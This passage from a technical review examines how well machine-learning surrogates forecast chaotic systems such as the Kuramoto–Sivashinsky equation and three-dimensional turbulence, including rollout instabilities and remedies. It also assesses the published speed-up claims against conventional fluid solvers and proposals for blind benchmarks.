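| Pathak and colleagues, 2018 | 200 | about 8 | from an error plot, no threshold |
| Fleddermann and colleagues | 60 | about 10 | error passes 0.5, one example |
| Shokar and colleagues | 22, 56, 144 | about 7 | by eye |
| Huang and colleagues | 22 | 11.9 | average error so far passes 0.1 |
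| Huang and colleagues | 200 | about 9 | by eye |

The fairest comparison across the years is at L = 200, where Huang and colleagues ran the 2018 scheme of 64 reservoirs alongside their own method. The older scheme's forecasts lasted about seven Lyapunov times and the new method's about nine. The 11.9 Lyapunov times at L = 22 are not comparable with the eight from 2018, because the smaller domain has room for only three growing waves, against about thirty at L = 200. The measures also differ. By the stricter measure, an ordinary reservoir at L = 22 scored only 2.4 Lyapunov times, although its forecast looked right for about five.

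The 11.9 also seems to come from a single, unusually easy forecast. The average error grew from 0.063% of the standard deviation after one Lyapunov time to 10% after 11.9, a 160-fold increase. Growth at the Lyapunov rate would have multiplied it by tens of thousands. The method may also suit this equation especially well. The number of functions it used implies that it treated each past value separately, without multiplying different values together. That is enough here because u ∂u/∂x is half the slope of u², which requires only squares of single values, but other equations may require products of different values.

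The surrogate formula gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy each gain requires. The estimates below assume steps of 0.25 time units, a Lyapunov exponent of 0.095 and a tolerance of 0.5.

| Horizon in Lyapunov times | One-step error required | Improvement over the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| 7 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 times |
| 8 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 times |
| 9 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55 times |
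| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 times |
| 12 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,100 times |

The four Lyapunov times gained between 2017 and 2026 therefore correspond to a one-step error about 55 times smaller. Much of the later work also had other aims, such as smaller reservoirs, faster training, or one network for many domain sizes, so a determined effort could probably get further than the table shows. Forecasts on clean simulated data could still improve a lot, since a conventional solver with 64-bit numbers could stay accurate for about 35 Lyapunov times, roughly as long as on the Lorenz equations.

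### Training on longer forecasts

One way to get longer forecasts is to train the network on long rollouts instead of single steps, so that it learns to avoid errors that grow later. Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025) proved in *Temporal horizons in forecasting* that chaos makes such training increasingly difficult.

Training repeatedly moves a network's weights in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss, its average forecast error. In a rollout, a tiny change in a weight slightly alters the first predicted state, and chaos then magnifies the difference. The slope of the loss therefore grows roughly as exp(λT), where T is the length of the training forecast. Because the size of the attractor limits the loss, the loss must rise and fall more often as the weights change, and the number of peaks and valleys also grows as exp(λT). For a training forecast of five Lyapunov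 times, that is a factor of about 150. In a periodic system, this roughness grows only in proportion to T.

Longer training forecasts do have an advantage. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues show that a network trained to forecast far ahead should also do well over short periods if it has learned the task, while one trained on short forecasts can do exponentially worse over long ones. The best training length is therefore a compromise. In their experiments on the Lorenz equations, a double pendulum and two other systems, it was usually longer than one step but different from the length of the forecast they wanted. In the one system where they checked, more computing time made longer training forecasts worthwhile. Their theory covers only networks that already approximate the system well, and they did not test it on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. However, the argument depends only on exponential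 error growth, which also occurs in this equation.

The same roughness appears when researchers know the form of the equations and only need to estimate a few parameters. With perfect data they can avoid it by fitting to short forecasts, because the correct parameters give zero error on those.

### Errors that the surrogate multiplies

Duraisamy found that surrogates of this equation magnify errors faster than its chaos alone would. To detect this before running a long forecast, Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, propose examining the Jacobian of the trained network. This matrix describes how much each number in the predicted state changes when each number in the input changes slightly. The size of its largest eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which the fastest-growing error increases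 in one step.

One study compared 29 surrogates of the equation. Two predicted the next state directly, while the other 27 predicted a rate of change, from which a conventional integration formula computed the next state. The two direct networks magnified errors at rates of 48 and 60 per time unit, about 500 times the Lyapunov exponent, and their forecasts failed within tens to hundreds of steps. For the other 27, the rate was at most 0.34, close to the 0.25 at which the equation's own fastest-growing ripple grows.

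The contrast is partly due to the very short steps, mostly 0.001 time units. With a thousand steps per time unit, an excess growth of only 5% per step compounds enormously. Reservoir computers and the transformer of Shokar and colleagues also predict the next state directly, but with steps of 0.25 and 1, and their forecasts last for several Lyapunov times. Predicting a rate of change is clearly better for very short steps, but these results do not show that direct prediction is always unstable.

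A stable surrogate can still be inaccurate. One of them had lost all forecasting skill after about 10,000 steps, or ten time units, which is roughly one Lyapunov time. Its existing errors grew slowly, but each step added too much new error. Ainslie and colleagues also found that the stability of these networks comes partly from spectral bias. The true equation damps fine ripples so quickly that the simplest integration formula would become unstable with the same step length. The networks avoid this instability because they have not learned the fast damping properly.

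Ainslie and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that penalises the errors the Jacobian would magnify. Errors grew more slowly over the first 100 steps with all three integration formulas they tried, but the improvement was small. For the formula that benefited most, the slower growth alone would leave the error about a sixth lower after 100 steps, which would extend the useful forecast by less than 0.2 Lyapunov times.

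### Conditions missing from the training data

A surrogate is more useful if it also works under conditions that researchers haven't simulated. Shokar and colleagues trained their transformer mainly on 5,000 recorded states at L = 22, then briefly on 500 states from each of six larger domains up to L = 200. The network received L as an input, which adjusted its internal calculations. Its training included no data from L = 56 or L = 144, yet its forecasts there stayed accurate for about as long as at L = 22. The long-run distributions of u and its slopes also closely matched the true ones at both new sizes. At L = 56, the network ran for 10,000 steps without becoming unstable.

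A Fourier neural operator, a common kind of surrogate that represents the state as a sum of waves, did worse. It failed to produce plausible patterns at L = 200, even though its training data included that domain size. Shokar and colleagues attribute this to its fixed limit of 28 wavenumbers, since about 31 are unstable in a domain that large.

They repeated the experiment on a simplified model of jets in the atmosphere, with random forcing that makes individual forecasts impossible. The parameter β measures how the effect of a planet's rotation changes with latitude, and it controls how many jets form and how often they merge. After training on nine values of β from 0.3 to 2.7, the surrogate reproduced these patterns well at four values outside the training set. It was less accurate at high β, perhaps because sudden changes in the jets are rarer there, so the training data contained fewer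 of them.

All the new values in both experiments lie between values used in training. For example, 56 is between 48 and 64, and 144 is between 128 and 200. The surrogate predicted behaviour correctly at these new values, which saves simulations, but it only had to interpolate. Predicting a new kind of behaviour is harder. In the food-chain experiment of Zhai and colleagues, most transformers failed to predict a collapse that lay beyond the range of the training data. A comparable test here would train only on domains up to L = 128 and forecast at L = 200.

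## Three-dimensional turbulence

The air behind a lorry and the gas in a jet engine are turbulent: they move in swirls, or eddies, of many sizes at once. The Navier–Stokes equations describe such flows. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity, p the pressure divided by the density, ν the viscosity and f any force that stirs the fluid. Through the term (u·∇)u the flow carries itself along, which breaks large eddies into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones still. Energy passes down this cascade until viscosity turns it into heat. Between the largest and the smallest eddies, the energy at wavenumber k falls roughly as k^(−5/3), so the large eddies hold most of it. The usual unit of time is the large-eddy turnover time, roughly how long one of the largest eddies takes to turn once.

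In direct numerical simulation, a computer solves these equations on a grid fine enough for the smallest eddies. The computation required depends on the Reynolds number Re, which is the flow's typical speed times its size, divided by the viscosity. The ratio of the largest eddies' size to the smallest's grows as Re^(3/4), so a three-dimensional grid needs about Re^(9/4) points. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, and *Generative AI for fast and accurate statistical computation of fluids* (Molinaro, Lanthaler and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the total computation grows as Re³. A tenfold increase in the Reynolds number therefore requires a thousand times as much computation. At a Reynolds number of a million, typical of a turbine, the grid would need about 30 trillion points.

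Biferale and Buzzicotti (2026), in *Generative AI in Turbulence*, warn that researchers too easily take success on the Lorenz or Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equations as evidence that a method will work for three-dimensional turbulence. They consider it a different class of problem, with far more active variables, rough velocity fields and frequent extreme events. Even two-dimensional flows, a popular test for surrogates, are often much smoother. As a very different use of AI, they mention a 2026 computer-checked proof by an OpenAI system that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity in finite time even under smooth forcing, which addresses a Millennium Prize problem.

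### How far ahead chaos allows a forecast

Small eddies turn over faster than large ones, so tiny errors grow quickly at first and more slowly as they spread to larger eddies. Inubushi, Saiki and colleagues (2023) explain in *Characterizing Data Assimilation in Navier-Stokes Turbulence with Transverse Lyapunov Exponents* that the time scale of the smallest eddies largely sets the Lyapunov exponent. In a very turbulent flow, the Lyapunov time is therefore much shorter than the turnover time of the large eddies.

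A rough calculation shows what this means for a forecast. In the cascade, an eddy of size ℓ has a turnover time proportional to ℓ^(2/3), so halving the size multiplies the time by 0.63. Suppose that an error needs one turnover to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. It then reaches the largest eddies after at most

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … ≈ 2.7

large-eddy turnover times, however small it was at the start. This is the multi-scale butterfly effect, and it makes better measurement almost useless beyond a certain point. Biferale and Buzzicotti note that even the random thermal motion of molecules can affect the largest eddies within a few turnover times.

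*Staying on the Attractor* (Dai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of chaos in a milder flow, with a Reynolds number low enough to simulate on a grid of 128 × 128 × 128 points. Random forcing stirred the largest eddies. Two simulations had the same forcing but starting velocities that differed by 0.1%, and the difference between them grew by a factor of e every 1.15 turnover times. Their correlation stayed above 0.9 for seven turnover times and fell below 0.5 after ten. This fits the perfect-model formula well. By that formula, an error of 0.1% should grow to about 44% in seven turnover times, and a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a difference of 45%.

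The team then trained a U-Net, a network that processes the flow at several resolutions, to predict the state 0.05 turnover times ahead. It had 28 million parameters and trained on about 1,800 states from 11 simulations. Its typical rollout failed after 21 steps, or about one turnover time.

Chaos amplifies errors too slowly to explain this failure. The network's error after one step was about 5%. When Dai and colleagues started two true simulations 5% apart, the correlation between them took six turnover times to fall to 0.5. In 1.15 turnover times, chaos would raise a 5% error to about 14%, but the network's rollout multiplied the flow's total energy by more than seven.

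### Three ways a rollout fails

Dai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure:

- In a blow-up, the energy keeps growing. This happened to the U-Net.
- In a freeze, the network returns almost the same state that it received. The energy can look normal, but the eddies have stopped moving.
- In statistical drift, the flow keeps moving with a plausible total energy, but its small eddies become much too strong or too weak.

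A test of energy alone would miss freezing and drift. A Fourier neural operator, for example, kept its energy in a plausible range for 408 steps but had frozen by step 17. The team therefore counted a rollout as failed once its energy had changed by a factor of e², about 7.4, or once its state had changed by less than 3% per step for three steps in a row. The real flow changes by 10% to 25% per step. Neither criterion detects drift, which the team measured separately.

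To find the cause of the blow-ups, they added tiny disturbances to a state and measured how much one step magnified them, first in the true simulation and then in the network.

| Disturbance | Growth in one step, true flow | Growth in one step, U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest-growing one found | 1.036 | 2.86 |
| Shaped like the network's own error | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Random, mostly in the smallest eddies | 0.417 | 1.04 |

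In the network, a disturbance that grew 2.86-fold at every step would become about 190 times larger in five steps. In the true flow, even the fastest-growing disturbance found would grow by less than a fifth in that time. The network's fastest-growing disturbance also had almost nothing in common with the true flow's, so the network had introduced a new instability rather than exaggerated a real one.

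This was possible because every training state came from a true simulation and so lay on the attractor. In a rollout, the network's own errors soon take it off the attractor, into states it was not trained on.

Several established methods train networks on imperfect inputs, made either by adding random noise or by using the network's own predictions. The training target, however, is usually the future of the original, undisturbed state. This target is nearly correct for fine random noise, because viscosity removes more than half of it in one step. It is wrong for the large-scale errors that a surrogate makes, because the true flow leaves those almost unchanged. The network then learns to return to the original path in a single step, which the real fluid would not do.

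### Training on states off the attractor

The remedy is to simulate what the true flow would do from the disturbed state itself. Dai and colleagues call this off-attractor supervision. They collected 242 states of three kinds:

1. 132 states came from the network's own rollouts, 4 to 32 steps after the start.
2. 66 came from deliberate attacks, in which an algorithm searched for small disturbances that made the network freeze, magnify errors or violate physical laws.
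3. 44 were true states with an added disturbance that the real flow either magnifies or strongly damps.

They ran the conventional solver for four steps from each state and used the results as the correct answers. These examples made up 30% of the data in the network's further training, and ordinary data made up the rest. Every other method in the comparison started from the same partly trained network and received the same amount of further training.

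| Training method | Steps before failure | Error at step 15 | Enstrophy relative to true flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-step training | 21 | 3.50 | 932 |
| Random noise on inputs | 29 | 1.28 | 576 |
| Own predictions as inputs ("pushforward") | 24 | 1.14 | 1,771 |
| Training on four-step rollouts | 89 | 0.83 | 32.6 |
| Generative clean-up of each prediction | 88 | 1.03 | 17.7 |
| Off-attractor supervision | 721 | 0.74 | 7.4 |

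A prediction with an error of 1 is no better than predicting zero velocity everywhere. Enstrophy, the average squared rate of rotation, depends mainly on small eddies.

Extra simulation alone did not explain the improvement, since the network lasted only 47 steps when given about the same number of new simulated states from ordinary runs. The mix of examples also mattered. Without states from its own rollouts, the network lasted 54 steps, and with only those states it froze at step 86. After the full treatment, the fastest-growing disturbance grew by a factor of 1.01 per step. The network's one-step error was slightly higher than before even though its rollouts lasted longer, so one-step accuracy was a poor guide to how long a rollout would last.

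The result held across five training runs, which lasted between 705 and 784 steps, and a simpler version of the method raised the number of steps from 77 to 540 in a flow with higher viscosity. It helped the Fourier neural operator much less, from 17 steps to 35. Both flows had low Reynolds numbers, so the method is still unproven in the strongly turbulent flows for which engineers most need surrogates.

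### What a rollout of 721 steps predicts

The 721-step rollout covers 36 turnover times, or about 31 Lyapunov times, but it predicted where individual eddies would be for only about one turnover time. Even with off-attractor supervision, the error passed 1 near step 20.

The one-step error is enough to explain this. If each step adds a new error of 5% and errors grow by a factor of e every 23 steps, the surrogate formula predicts that the error will reach 100% after 15 steps. Without chaos, the same errors could add up to 100% after 20 steps, so chaos contributes little. To stay correlated with the true flow for seven turnover times, as the two true simulations did with each other, the network would need a one-step error about a thousand times smaller.

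This network could not achieve that, because it did not receive the random forcing as an input. Dai and colleagues found that different forcing changes the next state by nearly 1%. With an unavoidable error that large at each step, the formula gives a horizon of about two turnover times. The horizon of seven turnover times applies to simulations that share the same forcing, so it overstates what a perfect surrogate could have done here. Even so, the ordinary network's blow-up after one turnover time was avoidable.

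The long-run statistics improved greatly but were still wrong. Over the last third of the first 200 steps, the enstrophy was 7.4 times too high, while the rollouts increasingly smoothed the visible flow. The network still barely damped the fine disturbances that the real flow more than halves in one step. Its best statistical result was the spread of eight rollouts from slightly different starts, which was 91% of the true spread after 200 steps but had been about three times too large at step 100. A rollout of 721 steps therefore shows that the surrogate is stable, which is necessary but not sufficient for good long-run statistics.

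### Spectral bias

Duraisamy gives two reasons to expect surrogates to reproduce fine detail poorly: the way networks learn and missing data. The first reason is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn coarse patterns faster than fine ones. He explains it with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how adjusting a network's weights slightly to correct its output at one point changes its output at other points. Each eigenvalue of this matrix sets how fast training removes one pattern of error. For smooth networks, the eigenvalue for a wave of wavenumber k falls roughly as k^(−2), so training time grows as k², and detail ten times finer takes about a hundred times longer to learn.

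Duraisamy tested whether training time grows with the square of the wavenumber by training a small network on the sum of four sine waves of equal height, with wavenumbers 1, 3, 7 and 15. The finest wave took 158 times as many training steps as the coarsest, somewhat fewer than the 225 times a square law would give. In a turbulent flow whose largest eddies are 10,000 times the size of its smallest, the same law would require 100 million times as much training for the smallest eddies. He concludes that no practical amount of training could achieve uniform accuracy at all scales.

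That extrapolation is doubtful, because the law does not hold for every network. Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) trained five kinds of model to solve the Poisson equation, −u″ = f, a far simpler problem than turbulence, in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*. Some models learned each wavenumber at its own rate, but in ordinary dense networks the remaining error was about equally large at all but the lowest wavenumbers. The true solution is weaker at high wavenumbers, so the error exceeds the signal above some wavenumber, even though the network has not learned fine waves more slowly than coarse ones. Such a network needs a lower error overall to get the fine waves right, and the k² law does not determine how much training that takes.

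The training method also affects accuracy. In *RepNN* (2026), a more sophisticated optimizer reduced one network's error nearly tenfold on a rapidly oscillating problem but hardly helped a Fourier neural operator.

Turbulence makes the problem worse because the usual training loss, mean squared error, gives little weight to small eddies. In an ideal k^(−5/3) spectrum, eddies less than a hundredth the size of the largest hold under 5% of the energy. A network could erase all of them and still have a low loss, even though most of the energy turns into heat at those scales. In Dai and colleagues' ordinary U-Net, the one-step error near the smallest scales was three times as large as the signal. They found that this small-scale error damaged the statistics of a rollout but did not determine when the rollout failed.

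### Why squared error blurs the details

Duraisamy's second argument would apply even to a network that trained perfectly. Researchers often store only a coarse version c of the full flow u, and many different flows share the same coarse version. Let ū be the average of all flows that are consistent with c. If a network predicts g, its expected squared error is

E|u − g|² = |ū − g|² + E|u − ū|²

Only the first term depends on the network, and it is zero when g = ū. The prediction that minimizes this loss is therefore the average, which blurs the small eddies.

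Suppose an eddy too small to appear in the coarse data is equally likely to turn clockwise (+1) or anticlockwise (−1). Predicting no eddy (0) always gives a squared error of 1. Guessing a direction at random gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 otherwise, or 2 on average. Training on squared error therefore favors leaving the eddy out, even though the real flow always contains one.

Duraisamy concludes from this that in many such problems "no architecture or training procedure can fully recover" what coarse data discard. A network that sees only one coarse state indeed can't fully recover the actual details. But the blur comes from the squared-error loss, and another kind of training can avoid it.

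### Sampling the missing details

A generative model can sample one of the possible flows instead of averaging them. Molinaro and colleagues did this with GenCFD, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a realistic flow remains. They tested it on three-dimensional flows that began from nearly identical conditions. Networks trained on squared error smeared out the thin, fast-spinning vortices and gave almost the same answer every time. GenCFD reproduced the energy spectrum down to the smallest resolved scales and was about ten times as accurate as those networks in predicting the variation between possible flows.

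Duraisamy accepts that generative models can produce realistic statistics, but objects that a sampled eddy need not be the one that was there. An experiment by Oommen, Khodakarami and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Turbulent Flows with Generative Models*, supports both points. They reconstructed detailed images of an air jet from coarse ones, training the same network in two ways. One was adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish reconstructions from real images, and the first learns to make that harder.

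| Training | Error in the image | Error in the energy spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.054 | 0.160 |
| Adversarial | 0.066 | 0.011 |

Adversarial training made the spectrum about fifteen times as accurate but the image slightly less accurate, because some of the sharp details were in the wrong places. This is an improvement for an engineer who needs the typical strength of small eddies, but not for someone who needs to know where a particular eddy will be.

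Even the true small-scale details can sometimes be recovered from a history of coarse states and the equations. Inubushi and colleagues ran a simulation and continuously copied only its large eddies into a second one, which started with different small eddies. The small eddies in the second simulation converged on the true ones when the copied part included wavenumbers up to 0.23/η, where η is the size at which viscosity takes over. They did not converge at 0.20/η or below. A full simulation resolves wavenumbers up to about 1.5/η, so a record near this limit could hold several hundred times fewer numbers per snapshot and still determine the small eddies. Duraisamy's claim is therefore too strong for mild coarse-graining with a continuous record, but it still holds for much coarser data, which includes most practical data.

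### Generative forecasts of turbulence

Oommen and colleagues also used adversarial training to forecast three-dimensional turbulence, at a somewhat higher Reynolds number than Dai and colleagues. They trained on only 160 states from one simulation. The forecast kept a realistic energy spectrum for five turnover times and matched the positions of the true eddies well for about four. The two studies calculate turnover time differently, so these results aren't directly comparable with the single turnover time in Dai and colleagues' study. Oommen and colleagues' network also received four past states and predicted the next four together, so the whole forecast took only nine passes and had fewer chances to go wrong. GenCFD produced noisy flows when trained on the same 160 states.

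With more data, diffusion models do better. *Lost in Latent Space* (Rozet, Ohana and colleagues, 2025) compared them with comparable networks trained on squared error, using compressed versions of two-dimensional flows and of three-dimensional turbulence in interstellar gas. The diffusion models were consistently more accurate over rollouts, even when the data were compressed up to a thousandfold. Predicting an average has an advantage under squared error, but in a rollout the blurred average becomes the next input, and a real flow would never be in such a state.

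Generative training still leaves some problems. *Lazy Diffusion* (2025) shows that the standard way of adding noise in a diffusion model hides the small eddies first, so the model can fail to learn them well. Adjusting the noise to the flow's spectrum helped in two-dimensional turbulence and ocean data. In *FourierFlow* (2025), generative models that predicted one step at a time did worse than those that generated several steps together, and ordinary multi-step surrogates came close to the best generative ones. The generative clean-up in Dai and colleagues' comparison froze after 88 steps.

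Another approach is to pretrain one large network on many kinds of simulation and then adapt it to a new flow. Dai and colleagues tested DPOT, a network designed for such pretraining, but trained it from scratch on their own data. It failed after 11 steps, but this result does not show how a pretrained version would perform.

Biferale and Buzzicotti consider it an open question which generative method, if any, will work best for forecasting fully three-dimensional turbulence. Diffusion models can already generate the paths of single particles in such a flow with the correct statistics, even for accelerations rarer and stronger than any in the training data. Generating a whole flow is much harder because even moderate Reynolds numbers require billions of grid points, about a thousand times as many as Dai and colleagues used, and researchers lack the thousands of independent simulations that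 training would need. Biferale and Buzzicotti regard solving the Navier–Stokes equations as the only fully reliable method for flows of that size.

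## Published claims that surrogates outrun fluid solvers

A surrogate that is less accurate than a conventional solver is worth having only if it saves enough time. Many papers report speed-ups, ranging from about 20% to a millionfold. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) checked how researchers had measured these speed-ups and found most of the comparisons unfair.

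McGreivy and Hakim listed 258 researchers in the field and checked the titles of everything each had published since 2016. They also looked at every paper that cited either of two well-known ones. From 358 candidates, they kept 82 that used machine learning to solve an equation from fluid mechanics or a related field and compared the time or computation this took with what a standard solver needed. The search ended in April 2023 and excluded weather and climate. It also excluded physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which have the equation built into their training loss, because specialists already knew that these are slower than solvers. In 76 of the 82 papers the authors claimed to beat the solver, in four they reported losing to it, and in two the results were similar or mixed.

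McGreivy and Hakim judged the 76 claims by two rules:

1. Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal run time. A solver runs much faster on a coarser grid, so it is unfair to time a rough surrogate against the very accurate solver that produced its training data. A comparison like that could make a solver look a thousand times faster than itself.
2. Compare with an efficient solver for the equation in question. A poor choice can be orders of magnitude slower than the best one.

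Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline because they broke at least one rule. Forty-two broke the first rule and 25 broke the second, including seven that broke both. Two more papers were doubtful, and the other 14 made fair comparisons, which tended to show smaller gains. These are the judgements of two people, McGreivy and Hakim, but they gave papers the benefit of the doubt and emailed each paper's authors. They received 15 replies covering 23 papers. Six expressed disagreement, and McGreivy and Hakim changed several entries as a result.

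### Ten results against stronger solvers

McGreivy and Hakim also reran ten of the comparisons with better solvers, and the solver now beat the network in seven. Five of the ten are below.

| Problem and network | Published result | Against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow, Fourier neural operator | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow, network inside a coarse solver | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
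| A pattern carried along by a flow, DeepONet | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, physics-informed DeepONet | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson equation, learned solver | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The stronger solver matched the Fourier neural operator's accuracy on a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, because it represents the flow in each cell by a small polynomial instead of a single number. The network's remaining sevenfold speed advantage came from running it on a graphics processor and the solver on a laptop.

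Chaos explains little of this, since the last three problems in the table are not chaotic. The networks lost on them because mathematicians have spent decades making solvers for simple equations fast. The reruns are also limited evidence, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple boundaries, where classical solvers are at their best.

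### How a thousandfold speed-up shrinks

As an invented example, suppose a solver takes 64 seconds to simulate a two-dimensional flow and a surrogate takes 0.064 seconds, which makes the surrogate 1,000 times faster. The surrogate's error is 3%, which the solver would match on a grid four times coarser in each direction. That grid has a sixteenth as many points and needs a quarter as many time steps, so the solver finishes in 1 second. At equal accuracy, the surrogate is about 16 times faster.

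The surrogate also has to be trained. If the training data take 500 runs of the fine-grid solver, or 32,000 seconds, and the training itself takes 28,000 seconds, the surrogate costs 60,000 seconds before its first forecast. It saves time overall only after N runs, where

N = (data cost + training cost) / (solver time − surrogate time) = 60,000 / (1 − 0.064) ≈ 64,000

| Number of runs | Surrogate, total seconds | Coarse solver, total seconds | Surrogate is |
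|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60,064 | 1,000 | 60 times slower |
| 10,000 | 60,640 | 10,000 | 6 times slower |
| 100,000 | 66,400 | 100,000 | 1.5 times faster |
| 1,000,000 | 124,000 | 1,000,000 | 8 times faster |

McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting this break-even number, though they did not require it for a fair comparison. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, made the same calculation for the paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator. Its main application needed 30,000 runs, each of which took 0.005 seconds with the network and 2.2 seconds with the solver, a 440-fold speed-up. But generating the data and training the network took about 12 hours, so the whole job took 12 hours instead of 18. This 1.5-fold gain is over the original, slower solver. If the network is seven times as fast as a better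 solver here, as it was in the rerun, that solver would have finished in under 20 minutes.

### Break-even points measured since

Huang, Wang and colleagues also measured break-even points for the Fourier neural operator on steady flow through a porous material. No network with an error below 1% broke even before about 31,000 runs, even though the network ran on a graphics processor and the solver on a single processor core. With 1,000 training examples, the break-even point rose from 31,000 runs on a 64 × 64 grid to 920,000 on a 512 × 512 grid. The network's accuracy depended mainly on the amount of training data, so a finer grid required more computation but hardly improved accuracy, and a solver on a coarse grid could still match that accuracy.

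In *Breakeven complexity* (2026), Zhang, Marwah and colleagues ran networks and solvers on the same type of graphics processor. On two-dimensional versions of the Navier–Stokes and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equations, surrogates typically needed hundreds of thousands of runs to break even. For flow past several obstacles, they needed only a few thousand, because even a slightly coarser grid ruined the solver's accuracy and so it could not match the network with little computation. The break-even point also fell as the team made problems harder by adding dimensions, lengthening the forecast or raising the Reynolds number.

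Zhang and colleagues conclude that surrogates have more potential than McGreivy and Hakim suggest in their review, because the hard problems are the ones that matter in practice. This is a good argument, but the surrogates' errors grew as the problems got harder, and an early break-even point doesn't help an engineer who can't accept those errors.

### Missing failures

The second half of McGreivy and Hakim's review is about what researchers leave out. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that described results as good or bad, 220 gave only good results, 12 gave both, and none gave only bad ones. Some papers reported run times for some equations but not others, and in three, the abstract compared the network with a weaker solver than the main text did.

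They also compared the 76 papers with 60 papers on PINNs, whose authors almost certainly knew that their method was slower than a solver. Of the 76 papers, which all claimed to outperform a solver, 80% mentioned relative speed or compute use in the abstract. Only 8% of the PINN papers did, and only 12% mentioned it anywhere. The selection explains part of this difference, since a paper had to compare speeds to be among the 76, but 12% is still strikingly low. Some authors may have thought the point too obvious to mention, but a newcomer would not have learned from their papers that PINNs were slower.

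McGreivy was once such a newcomer, as he describes in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* (2025). In 2019, as a doctoral student, he tried PINNs on the equations of plasma physics. He started from an example in the paper that introduced the method and replaced its equation with another very simple one. The result looked nothing like the exact solution until he tuned the network extensively, and on slightly harder equations tuning did not help. He presented the failure only on a poster at an obscure conference. It took two years for anyone to publish a paper on how PINNs fail, while the original paper was eventually cited 14,000 times.

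From this and similar problems in other fields, McGreivy concludes that AI has done less for science than it appears to. He thinks scientists adopt AI partly because it brings them citations, jobs and money, and admits that salaries were one of his own motives. He expects AI to be "a normal tool of incremental, uneven scientific progress" unless there are major breakthroughs, which he considers unlikely.

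McGreivy's evidence supports the conclusion about specialised networks well but is much less informative about the breakthroughs. When he writes of scientists using AI, he means special-purpose models such as PINNs or the protein-folding system AlphaFold, which are different from language-model agents that carry out research. He also doubts that systems able to automate science completely will come soon, if ever, but his review of fluid solvers doesn't test that.

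### Where the speed-ups are real

In a published comment, *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, Brandstetter (2024) accepts that fair comparisons have been a problem, but still calls the approach promising and asks for stronger benchmark problems. According to McGreivy, Brandstetter also expects AI to do better in complex industrial applications than on the simple equations in the review. Brandstetter co-founded a company that sells AI-driven simulations, so he has an interest in the answer, but independent evidence now supports him. Stephan Hoyer's team at Google had reached conclusions similar to McGreivy and Hakim's. Hoyer moved on to weather and climate, and the speed-ups in weather forecasting are real.

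*Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) compares one type of network with well-chosen solvers at equal accuracy on three problems. It excludes the computation used for training, which is reasonable for a surrogate that many people will use for years. When moderate accuracy was enough, the network was faster on all three problems. When high accuracy was required, the solvers were the better choice on all three because the networks could not reach that accuracy. On flow through a porous material, eight times as much training data cut the network's error by slightly less than half.

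The reasons for the speed-ups differed. On a chaotic two-dimensional flow, the network was about ten times faster because it replaced many short time steps with one long one, although it did roughly as much arithmetic. The third problem was to predict the air pressure on the surface of a car. The network's average error was 12% to 13.5%, and the industrial solver OpenFOAM took about half an hour on 256 processor cores to reach an error of 12%. (The two errors are relative to different reference solutions, so the match is approximate.) The network avoided most of the solver's work by predicting only the surface pressure and not the air flow around the car. The target was also a steady average flow, so the network did not have to predict chaotic motion. But its errors were much larger for some cars than others, which is a risk for a designer looking for unusual shapes.

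### Tests with hidden answers

Fairer rules do not help much if researchers can still choose which results to report. A network starts training from random weights, so its test score varies from run to run, and a team can retrain it until the score looks good. Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, propose keeping the test data secret to prevent this. Teams submit their forecasts, and an independent referee scores them and publishes the ranking.

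The first two test systems are the Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equations. Each method receives twelve scores for short forecasts, long-run statistics, noisy or scarce data, and parameter values missing from the training set. A perfect forecast scores 100 and a trivial one, such as all zeros, scores 0. In the organisers' first trials, a reservoir computer scored 99.9 for short forecasts on one of the systems. For long-run statistics after training on noisy data, it scored −33, worse than the trivial forecast. Reporting only the first score would have been very misleading.

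Other groups have begun to use the framework. *Metric-Aware Hybrid Forecasting for the CTF4Science Lorenz Challenge* (2026) describes an entry that combined several methods because reservoir computers and transformers worked better as parts of a forecast than alone. *CTF4Nuclear* (2026) extends the idea to nuclear reactors and notes that popular collections of test problems such as PDEBench and The Well still let researchers report their own scores.

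In *The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework*, Yermakov, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on two seismic datasets, and on each only two methods beat the trivial forecasts. Panda, the pretrained network that forecast unfamiliar chaotic systems well, scored −99 on one dataset and −100 on the other. The test is harsh because seismic waves are very different from the small chaotic systems Panda was trained on, but it is a reasonable test of a general-purpose forecaster. Yermakov and colleagues conclude that the field is "far from anything useful for practitioners".

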